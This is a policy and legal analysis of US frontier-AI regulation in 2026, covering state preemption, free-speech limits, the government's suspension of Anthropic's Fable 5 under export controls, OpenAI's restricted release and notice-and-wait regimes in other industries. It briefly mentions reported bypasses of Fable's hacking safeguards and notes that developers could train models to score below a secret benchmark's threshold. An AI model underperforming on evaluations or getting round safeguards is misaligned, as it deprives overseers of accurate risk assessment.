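Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (preemption). The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the FTC has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or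 Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

EPIC is right that an order to federal officials does not repeal a state law. An agency can sometimes override one, but only through binding rules that Congress has authorised it to make, and a policy statement is not such a rule. The administration could also argue that one state is regulating the whole country's AI industry, but California's AI rules are in a fairly strong position against that argument because they apply equally to local and outside developers. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on the sale of pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

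Political pressure can stop state AI bills where legal arguments have not. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill died in the Senate.

Congress could settle the matter by statute. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, although "new" could mean only obligations created after the bill became law, which would spare SB 53. The clause would also bar states from requiring certification or approval before release, though the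 bill creates no federal approval to replace it.

The technology industry wants a single national standard. CCIA, a trade association, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). CCIA's president also warned that inconsistent rules would burden small businesses most (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). That concern is reasonable for AI law in general, but SB 53 and RAISE reserve their main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. A company can also meet both states' deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

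Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said an earlier draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, while the July bill sets no end date. Trahan's rewrite addresses Carson's objection by overriding only state laws that protect the public less than the federal law does.

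If Illinois later required 30 days' notice before every release, the July text would probably block the law, but the rewrite would probably let it stand. The comparison would be harder if a state required reports of more kinds of incident but gave developers longer to file them, because a judge would have to decide which law was more protective.

### Free speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech as well as to prevent it. A developer could argue that requiring a public risk report forces it to give an opinion on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court's rulings bind the federal trial judges who would hear a challenge to SB 53.

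California's best reply is that governments may require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed compulsory disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if it serves a legitimate purpose and is not too burdensome. A test result showing whether a model helped build a working cyberattack is closer to fact than a platform's definition of hate speech. Requiring a company to explain why it accepts the remaining risk is more vulnerable to a challenge, because those reasons are closer to opinion.

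In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), another appeals court rejected a First Amendment challenge to a rule that made investment managers disclose their holdings to the regulator. By that reasoning, a rule requiring a confidential notice to the government 30 days before release would be easier to defend than the public reporting rules that California and New York chose.

Requiring approval before publication raises a more serious objection, because courts are extremely reluctant to let officials stop speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could compare them to source code, which a federal appeals court treated as protected speech in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The Supreme Court has not decided whether weights are speech.

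The government could answer that it is regulating what a model does, not what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at the software's function. A licence that depended on whether a model could carry out cyberattacks would fit that reasoning, but one that depended on the model's political views would not.

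The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also be vulnerable on procedural grounds if courts applied *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) to models. In that case, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film, and to prove their case there. Under the bill, the secretary has the burden of proof at the hearing, but ordinary court review must wait for a final order, which could take 45 days. A developer can claim earlier that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. Congress could reduce the risk by allowing a judge to review a provisional order within days.

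### Acting without a new statute

An agency has only the powers Congress gives it. No existing law clearly creates a general licensing requirement for AI models, and the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear authorisation for decisions of great economic and political importance. An agency that relied on an old statute to require a licence before release would probably lose in court. Export controls are the main exception, because they already let officials require licences for particular exports.

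A reporting duty has a better chance of surviving in court. Opponents of Biden's order argued that the Defense Production Act was meant for surveys of defence industries, not for continuous supervision of AI companies. Supporters can answer that section 705 gives the government a broad power to collect information, which it has long used for compulsory surveys of industry, and that companies would still decide whether to release their models. Trump revoked the order before any court settled the question. While the Act's powers remain in force, a future president could revive the quarterly report and require it to include planned release dates, but a successor could cancel it just as quickly.

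## How did a voluntary American review come to control releases in 2026?

The voluntary review came to control releases because the government could use a separate power when it found cooperation insufficient. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit its newest model to customers the government had approved. Officials had not yet finished the rules for the voluntary review when either event happened.

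### What the order provides

In May, the White House abruptly postponed the signing of Executive Order 14409 after inviting leading AI executives to attend (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The version President Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30. BGR notes that it also added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the review's drafters must consult.

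Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark. The NSA's director uses it, in consultation with other security and science officials, to decide which models are covered. The benchmark measures only how good a model is at hacking, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

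Officials also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies, and can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

The government's 30 days come before the model's release to those partners, which may happen much earlier than its public release. Press reports often describe the 30 days instead as the period before public release. If a developer gives officials access on 1 March and waits the full 30 days, its partners can have the model on 31 March. If they then try it out for a month, the public will get it at the end of April. The order sets no length for the partners' stage and no date by which officials must give an opinion.

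The clause ruling out mandatory licensing only prevents officials from using section 3 to create a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. They keep the powers that Congress has granted in other laws, and under section 5 the order does not impair any department's existing legal authority. An official who wanted to stop a release could therefore leave the review voluntary and act under one of those other laws.

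The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or officials had too little time. It also said that gathering sensitive details about models in federal computer systems could attract attackers. But the government had already intervened without the review by the time this analysis appeared in July.

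### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even if that person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

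The government was worried about a reported way to bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. After reviewing a demonstration, the company considered the weakness narrow. It said the demonstration had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

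David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a very different account (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious weakness in the model, and officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said they turned to export controls only after the company refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

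Outside evidence doesn't settle which side was right about the danger. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order. But on 9 June, the head of the British AI institute's testing team had said his group had made substantial progress towards a broad method of bypassing Fable's safeguards (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It was unclear whether that finding had influenced Commerce.

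On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. It also let foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners use the model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The restriction on Fable 5 remained.

Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Bove described the result as a fragile truce (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

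### Did earlier access protect Anthropic?

The government knew about these capabilities before June. Sacks acknowledged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April to warn officials about an earlier Mythos model's hacking ability. The company also had a testing agreement with CAISI. Anthropic says that in the weeks before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private testers and its own staff spent a combined thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. It has not said how many of those hours were the government's.

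This cooperation did not prevent the suspension. A testing agreement lets officials examine a model but does not give the developer a right to release it. Anthropic also could not have used the new framework, which officials had until August to finish. Even a complete framework might not have helped, because the order does not protect developers that take part from other laws.

A good reason not to give companies complete protection is that evaluators can miss a flaw that someone else finds the day after launch, and the government should be able to respond. But a developer that has submitted its model for testing can fairly expect officials to explain a new concern in writing and allow time for an answer. Sacks says Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, while Anthropic says it never received the details. An order that required officials to record their evidence and the company's reply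 would have made it easier to tell who was right.

### How an is-informed letter works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. It normally publishes rules that list the items and destinations. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also privately notify a single company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a named export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that usually precedes a new rule.

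Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A letter may give officials time to write a broader public rule. The Anthropic letter was unusual because it covered every foreign national in every country, rather than a few suspicious buyers.

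To reach that result, Commerce first treated Anthropic's models as items covered by export law. It then relied on a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a BIS regulation that allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Next, it treated letting someone use a model over the internet as a release of the model itself. Finally, it applied the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

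BIS could act without the approval of other departments. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same process. He also denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said it was based on an evaluation of the risk. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models.

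A developer that believes such a letter is unlawful still has good reason to obey it before challenging it. A wilful breach of the Act carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Act also exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies, so a challenger usually has to show that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they made a poor decision.

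### Is using a hosted model an export?

Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and the law applies more clearly to some parts of a model than to others. It applies most clearly to the weights, since sending them abroad is much like sending technical plans. But Anthropic kept its weights on its own servers, so a control on them would have restricted foreign employees who worked with them directly, not ordinary customers.

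A customer sends a question to a model and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release of the model stretches the rules considerably. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

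BIS's earlier advice supports the same conclusion. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, those opinions were still on BIS's website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. In January 2026 the House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign use of controlled technology through the cloud. The bill suggests that BIS lacks this power under existing law, but only weakly, since Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt. The opinions are stronger evidence because companies had relied on them for years.

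Commerce's best answer is distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copied its models' abilities this way. If a foreign company can extract most of what makes a model valuable, the government could argue that access amounts to a release. Harvard Law Review compares this with how export rules treat object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States still does not count as a deemed export.

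Rozenshtein describes a narrower theory, under which Commerce could control a model's answers. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it could justify blocking every answer to every foreigner only if the model's safeguards were poor. It also fits the letter badly, because the text Bloomberg published on 16 June names the two models rather than a kind of answer or a controlled tool.

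A licence requirement this broad is also difficult to justify on the military-intelligence ground. A model that can find unknown software flaws would interest foreign intelligence services, but the regulation covers only particular countries and uses, while Commerce required a licence even for someone like a Canadian accountant.

Anthropic had a possible argument of its own, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available. But if customers never receive the model, Anthropic cannot easily claim to have distributed it. Its stronger argument was that their access was not an export at all.

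Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the letter a week later. Courts often dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, but the case may continue if the government is likely to issue a similar order that could also expire before a judge rules.

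On balance, Commerce has a reasonable claim to control model weights. But Fable 5 went offline for 18 days because Commerce asserted a weak claim to control every foreigner's use of a hosted model.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI showed its next models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, to the government before launching them. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release them first to a small group of approved partners, according to Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. Lutnick discussed the models with Sam Altman and wanted the relevant agencies to test and approve them before a wider release.

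Altman told employees in a memo on 25 June that the government was approving access "customer by customer", as Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI announced the restriction the next day, when Commerce also allowed a few organisations to use Mythos 5 again. About 20 customers had approval at first. OpenAI publicly described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds more like notice than approval. If Altman's memo was accurate, OpenAI needed the government's consent for each customer.

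OpenAI accepted the limits because it expected them to lead to a broad release within weeks. But it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman wrote on X that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

It also maintained that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross its own risk threshold. Officials nevertheless considered the model about as capable as Mythos, though they had no published standard for deciding the question.

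No one has identified a legal order behind the White House's request, so OpenAI was formally free to refuse. But Anthropic's most capable public model had been offline for two weeks when OpenAI agreed. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that appointees were choosing who could use OpenAI's model with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

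Officials treated the two companies differently, although they considered the models similar. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic, which was already fighting a Pentagon decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and this made political motives easier to suspect. Another, less troubling explanation is that OpenAI had not yet released its model and agreed to a limited launch, whereas Anthropic's was already public and, according to Sacks, the company had refused to withdraw it.

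### The unpublished framework

Officials shared a draft of the voluntary framework with selected companies, which sent back changes. They finished it in early August and then presented the final text at a meeting. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, so companies relied largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. The White House did not plan to release the text, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished.

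Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended or heard about the meetings. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, they describe a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one.

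During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but leaves developers less time to fix a serious fault before the planned launch.

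The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This exclusion avoids a fight over whether publishing weights is protected speech, and it spares American open-model developers a delay while Chinese competitors advance quickly. But it leaves out the models for which advance notice matters most, since nobody can recall published weights.

Developers of open models also had little chance to influence the text because the White House largely left them out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia, which supports open models, did attend. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* that uninvited companies did not learn what the framework contained. A startup may not need to give officials a model, but it could still benefit from knowing when they would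 expect one.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. It was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, which makes it an obvious candidate for review. Axios reported on the release and on unanswered questions about the framework, but did not establish whether Astra had gone through the review. Because the reviews are private, there is no public record that a company took part unless the company or the government announces it.

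### Voluntary or licensing in practice?

The administration can argue that the review is voluntary because the order disclaims licensing and lets each developer decide whether to take part. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days. OpenAI agreed to the restrictions placed on it, and the White House described its work with developers as collaboration. The system is also voluntary in practice if a developer can skip the review and release its model without a penalty.

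Kessler's testimony in July made the review seem less voluntary. Asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, had already described the order as "voluntary in form". After Kessler's testimony, a developer deciding whether to submit a model had to consider what BIS might do if it refused.

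Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, went further and claimed that power over access had moved from the laboratories to the government. This is accurate for two developers in June. Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreigners and, because it could not separate them from Americans, could not operate at all without one. OpenAI needed approval for individual customers, though apparently no legal order required it. But by the time Constantin's article appeared on 18 July, Commerce had withdrawn its controls on Anthropic.

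The August framework is better understood as testing access that companies agree to under a threat, with no clear account of when officials will carry out the threat. As described by people who know its contents, it lacks two features of a general licensing system: a requirement that every covered developer apply, and a ban on release until the developer receives an answer.

The threat of suspension is not necessarily strong enough to make companies wait. If a developer loses the same amount of money for each day that a model is unavailable, a 30-day delay costs more than an 18-day suspension, so even a certain suspension would be cheaper than waiting. But the developer may use the 30 days for its own testing and lose much less. A suspension also disrupts customers who have built the model into their work, and on 12 June nobody knew how long the suspension would last. That uncertainty probably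 frightened other developers more than the eventual 18 days did.

Fear of suspension encourages companies to cooperate only if they think cooperation will protect them. Anthropic had given the government access and still received the letter. A rival could conclude that it should submit its next model earlier and follow every request. It could also decide that testing gives officials information they may use against it, and that nothing it shares will guarantee a release date.

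### Enforcing a rule that companies cannot read

Pressure can enforce a duty if the company knows what it must do and what will happen if it does not. Suppose a small developer that did not attend the August meetings trains a closed model that is good at finding software flaws. It wants to comply but cannot find out what counts as a covered model or which office to contact. It launches the model and receives an is-informed letter a few days later. From then on, it has a clear duty to stop foreign access unless it gets a licence, but it had no known duty to give notice before the launch.

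The large developers are in a better position, since they saw the text and can call the officials who wrote it. For them, a threat from BIS may work somewhat like enforcement of an understanding. But they must still rely on memory, because they could not copy the document, and the definition that triggers it is vague even to those who read it. If BIS acted against one of them, neither BIS nor the company could show the public whether the company had followed the rules.

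Brad Carson, who leads a political group that supports AI safety, called the approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". The first three criticisms are hard to dispute. Whether it was lawless depends on the export question, which no court has settled. Carson also thinks the government should be able to recall dangerous models if it does so openly and fairly. Anthropic similarly says officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute.

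The NSA has good reason to keep its benchmark secret, because a developer that had seen the tests could train a model to score below the threshold. But publishing the name of the office to contact, the time officials have to reply, or a developer's right to answer their concerns would not help anyone evade the tests.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use the export power more openly through 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on its main control list. Once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, they could publish a control in that category covering every model above a single threshold. Developers would then know when they needed a licence, though Commerce would still have to show that access to a hosted model is an export.

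A published control could also allow less drastic responses. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticises the lack of a trusted evaluation process and of remedies proportionate to the danger. If one safeguard had a flaw, officials might require the developer to disable the affected function for a week while it fixed the problem. An order covering all foreign nationals gave Anthropic no practical way to do so.

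Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". In September the White House moved towards what Trump called corporate self-policing, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. The accord Trump signed with six companies that month did not change the export powers BIS had used in June. Londono found that the accord still left developers unsure when the government could intervene, on what grounds and with which tools.

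## What have notice-and-wait rules in other industries shown?

American companies and agencies have had duties to notify, wait or consult since the 1970s, and they usually comply. How much these duties protect the public depends on what happens when officials run out of time and on who can sue. Merging companies may go ahead once the waiting period ends, even if officials haven't decided, while a chemical manufacturer must wait for a decision. The Endangered Species Act lets private citizens sue a federal agency that skips a required consultation.

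### The wait before a merger

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires companies to report large mergers and acquisitions before completing them. In July 2026 the threshold was $133.9 million, according to *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk. The buyer and seller notify the FTC and the Justice Department, which share responsibility for antitrust law. They must include certain internal documents about the deal's effect on competition.

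After filing, the companies must wait, generally for 30 days. If officials want to look more closely, they issue a "second request", a demand for documents and data that usually extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have complied. Companies that file on 1 March and hear nothing can complete the deal at the start of April. If officials instead issue a second request on 30 March and the companies take until 30 June to comply, the wait lasts until 30 July.

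The default rule favours the companies, which may complete the deal when the wait ends unless officials persuade a court to stop it. Officials' silence does not count as approval, so the government can still challenge the deal later.

Most deals pass quickly. Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal year 2025, and the two agencies took 18 enforcement actions against mergers, according to the FTC. The agencies issued 41 second requests, about 2 per cent of the deals reported, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Annual HSR Report*. Because companies file brief notices about every large deal, officials can concentrate on a few dozen.

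Two deals by Edwards Lifesciences, a medical device company, show the value of a waiting period. In July 2024 Edwards bought JC Medical without filing a notice. A day later it tried to buy JenaValve, the only other company with the same kind of heart valve in American clinical trials. The FTC investigated and sued to stop the second deal, and a judge blocked it with a preliminary injunction in January 2026.

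Edwards already owned JC Medical by then. The FTC's complaint alleged that Edwards had paid $115 million for it, just under the $119.5 million filing threshold at the time, and had separately invested another $25 million in the seller. The FTC learned of this while investigating the JenaValve deal, according to National Law Review's *FTC Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of HSR Avoidance* (2026). If Edwards had not pursued JenaValve, the FTC might never have learned about the first purchase. Edwards and the seller denied wrongdoing but agreed in July 2026 to pay $12 million, the largest penalty for failing to file, the FTC announced.

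### The price of acting early

A company that breaks the HSR Act can be liable for up to $53,088 a day (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). Penalties normally rise with inflation each January, but they did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data for the calculation (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

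Companies that file on time still break the rules if the buyer takes control before the waiting period ends, a violation known as "gun-jumping". On 26 July 2021 two oil companies under common management, XCL Resources and Verdun Oil, agreed to buy a third, EP Energy, for about $1.4 billion. The companies filed the required forms, but their agreement gave the buyers immediate control over much of EP's business. XCL made EP stop drilling new wells, and EP needed the buyers' approval to spend more than $250,000, according to the government's complaint. Verdun and EP also coordinated prices for some of EP's customers in Texas.

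The buyers gave back control on 27 October, after 94 days. The wait lasted until March 2022, when the FTC accepted a settlement requiring the companies to sell EP's entire business in Utah. Without that sale, the merger would have combined two of only four significant producers in the area. So the FTC could still fix the main problem even though the companies had broken the standstill.

In January 2025 the three companies agreed to pay about $5.7 million, a record for gun-jumping. It was the FTC's first such penalty in 25 years, according to Baker McKenzie's *FTC Imposes First “Gun-Jumping” Penalty in 25 years, in a Record Amount*. The Justice Department had also brought gun-jumping cases, including one that Legends Hospitality settled for $3.5 million in 2024 (Gibson Dunn, 2025).

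A judge approved the oil settlement in February 2026, four and a half years after the violation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) accepted the penalty as reasonable, though it was below the legal maximum, partly because the companies had spared the government a long case. For ten years the companies must also run a compliance programme and may not take control early in any future deal that the HSR Act covers.

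The penalty was about 0.4 per cent of the purchase price. Even the maximum for 94 days would have been about $5 million for each violator. A fine of that size is unlikely to be the main reason companies wait. They also know that the government can sue to block a deal or break it up later, and a completed merger of any size is hard to hide. Informal control by the buyer during the waiting period is much harder to detect, so the small number of gun-jumping cases is only weak evidence that such conduct is rare.

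False notices are a further problem. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued KKR, an investment firm, over at least 16 deals. It alleged that KKR had left required documents out of at least ten filings, altered documents in at least eight, and completed at least two deals without filing, according to Mondaq's *Another HSR Penalty Record* (2026). National Law Review's *KKR Agrees to Historic $250 Million Penalty for Alleged Violations* (2026) reports that the evidence included emails telling staff to revise documents "for HSR purposes".

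The Department of Justice (2025) counted more than 10,000 days of violations across the 16 deals, which at the current rate would allow a penalty of over $530 million. KKR disputed the allegations but agreed in August 2026 to pay $250 million. On 2 December, the court had not yet approved the settlement and asked for more details after KKR said the penalty would have no financial impact on the company (Perlman, 2026, *Judge Needs More Info On DOJ's $250M HSR Deal With KKR*). Daily fines can therefore grow large when a company files defective notices for years, but they may still not hurt the company.

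### Chemicals, before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making or importing a new chemical. The EPA can extend its review by another 90 days. Until 2016, the company could generally start if the EPA had not acted by the deadline.

Officials therefore had to find a problem and act on it before the deadline. They often had little safety data, because the law did not require companies to test a chemical before giving notice. In 2005 Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that the EPA had taken some action to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted since 1979. Companies could make most of the others without restrictions, even if the EPA had not established that they were safe.

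Congress reversed the default rule in June 2016. The EPA must now make a formal finding on the risk of each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. If the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company may start. If the chemical may pose such a risk, or the EPA lacks the information to judge, the agency must issue an order that restricts or prohibits the chemical until the concern is resolved. If the EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still can't start.

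The 2016 amendments turned a duty to notify and wait into a requirement to get consent, although companies still submit a document called a premanufacture notice. Before the amendments, a company that gave notice on 1 March and heard nothing could start manufacturing at the end of May. Now it must wait until it receives consent.

Delays became normal. The GAO found in 2023 that the EPA typically met the 90-day deadline for less than 10 per cent of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. *New Chemicals Analysis*, from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, found that 409 of 446 pending chemicals had been waiting for more than 90 days. Another count by the council found 416 of 453, including 307 that had been waiting for more than a year.

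The lobby's figures cover pending cases, which makes a typical review look slower than it is, because slow cases stay in the queue and quick ones leave. If the EPA received 20 notices a month, and finished ten of them in one month and the other ten in two years, the queue on an average day would hold 10 quick cases and 240 slow ones. So 96 per cent of pending cases would be slow, even though half of all notices got a quick answer. The GAO's figure doesn't have this problem, since it covers completed reviews, and it still shows that the EPA missed most of its deadlines.

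The EPA blamed its delays in reviewing new chemicals on shortages of staff and money. In 2025 the GAO put more weight on management and faulted the agency for lacking a standardised review process, according to Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*. But in *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed*, the GAO also criticised the EPA for drafting an improvement plan that did not identify the resources it would need. Both explanations are plausible, since Congress had required the agency to decide on every new chemical, whereas previously it could let most of them pass.

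Companies can sometimes avoid the full review by applying for an exemption, for example for a chemical they will make only in small amounts. These applications make up more than half of the total and have shorter review periods of 30 to 60 days, according to the EPA's *Statistics New Chemicals Program*. The EPA still assesses the chemicals' risks and can attach conditions.

It is harder to tell whether the new rule has made the public safer. It keeps dangerous chemicals off the market while officials study them, but it also delays chemicals that would replace more harmful ones already in use. The figures on delay do not measure how often either happens.

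### Consultation over endangered species

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult government biologists before they carry out, fund or authorise a project that may affect a protected species. It affects a private company only if the company's project needs federal money or a federal permit, as many mines and pipelines do.

The biologists work for the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. The agency first asks whether protected species may be present. If so, it assesses the likely effects, and for a major construction project it must prepare a written biological assessment. If the agency concludes that the project is unlikely to harm the species and the biologists agree in writing, the consultation ends there.

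Otherwise formal consultation begins. The two sides normally have 90 days to consult. The biologists then have 45 days to write an opinion on whether the project would jeopardise the species' survival or damage habitat the government has designated as critical. If it would, they must suggest alternatives, if any exist.

The agency formally keeps the final decision, but the Act forbids it to jeopardise a protected species, so an agency that ignores a negative opinion will probably lose in court. The Act also bars both the agency and a company seeking a permit from irreversibly committing resources during the consultation in a way that rules out the alternatives. A company can't, for example, pour a dam's foundations and then argue that it is too late to move the dam.

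People or groups whose interests a project would harm can enforce these duties by suing after giving 60 days' written notice, and the court may order the government to pay their legal costs. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), landowners, ranchers and conservation groups challenged a logging road that the Forest Service planned in an Idaho national forest. The Forest Service knew that endangered wolves might live there but had not prepared a biological assessment. A federal appeals court ordered the project halted until the agency complied. The challengers did not have to prove that the road would harm wolves, because the agency had skipped the assessment meant to determine this.

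An injunction has since become harder to get. In *Cottonwood Environmental Law Center v. U.S. Forest Service* (2015), the same court held that challengers must show that irreparable harm is likely, even when an agency has failed to consult. Congress can also exempt a project from the law, as it did in 1979 for a nearly finished dam in Tennessee that the Supreme Court had stopped the year before to protect a small fish.

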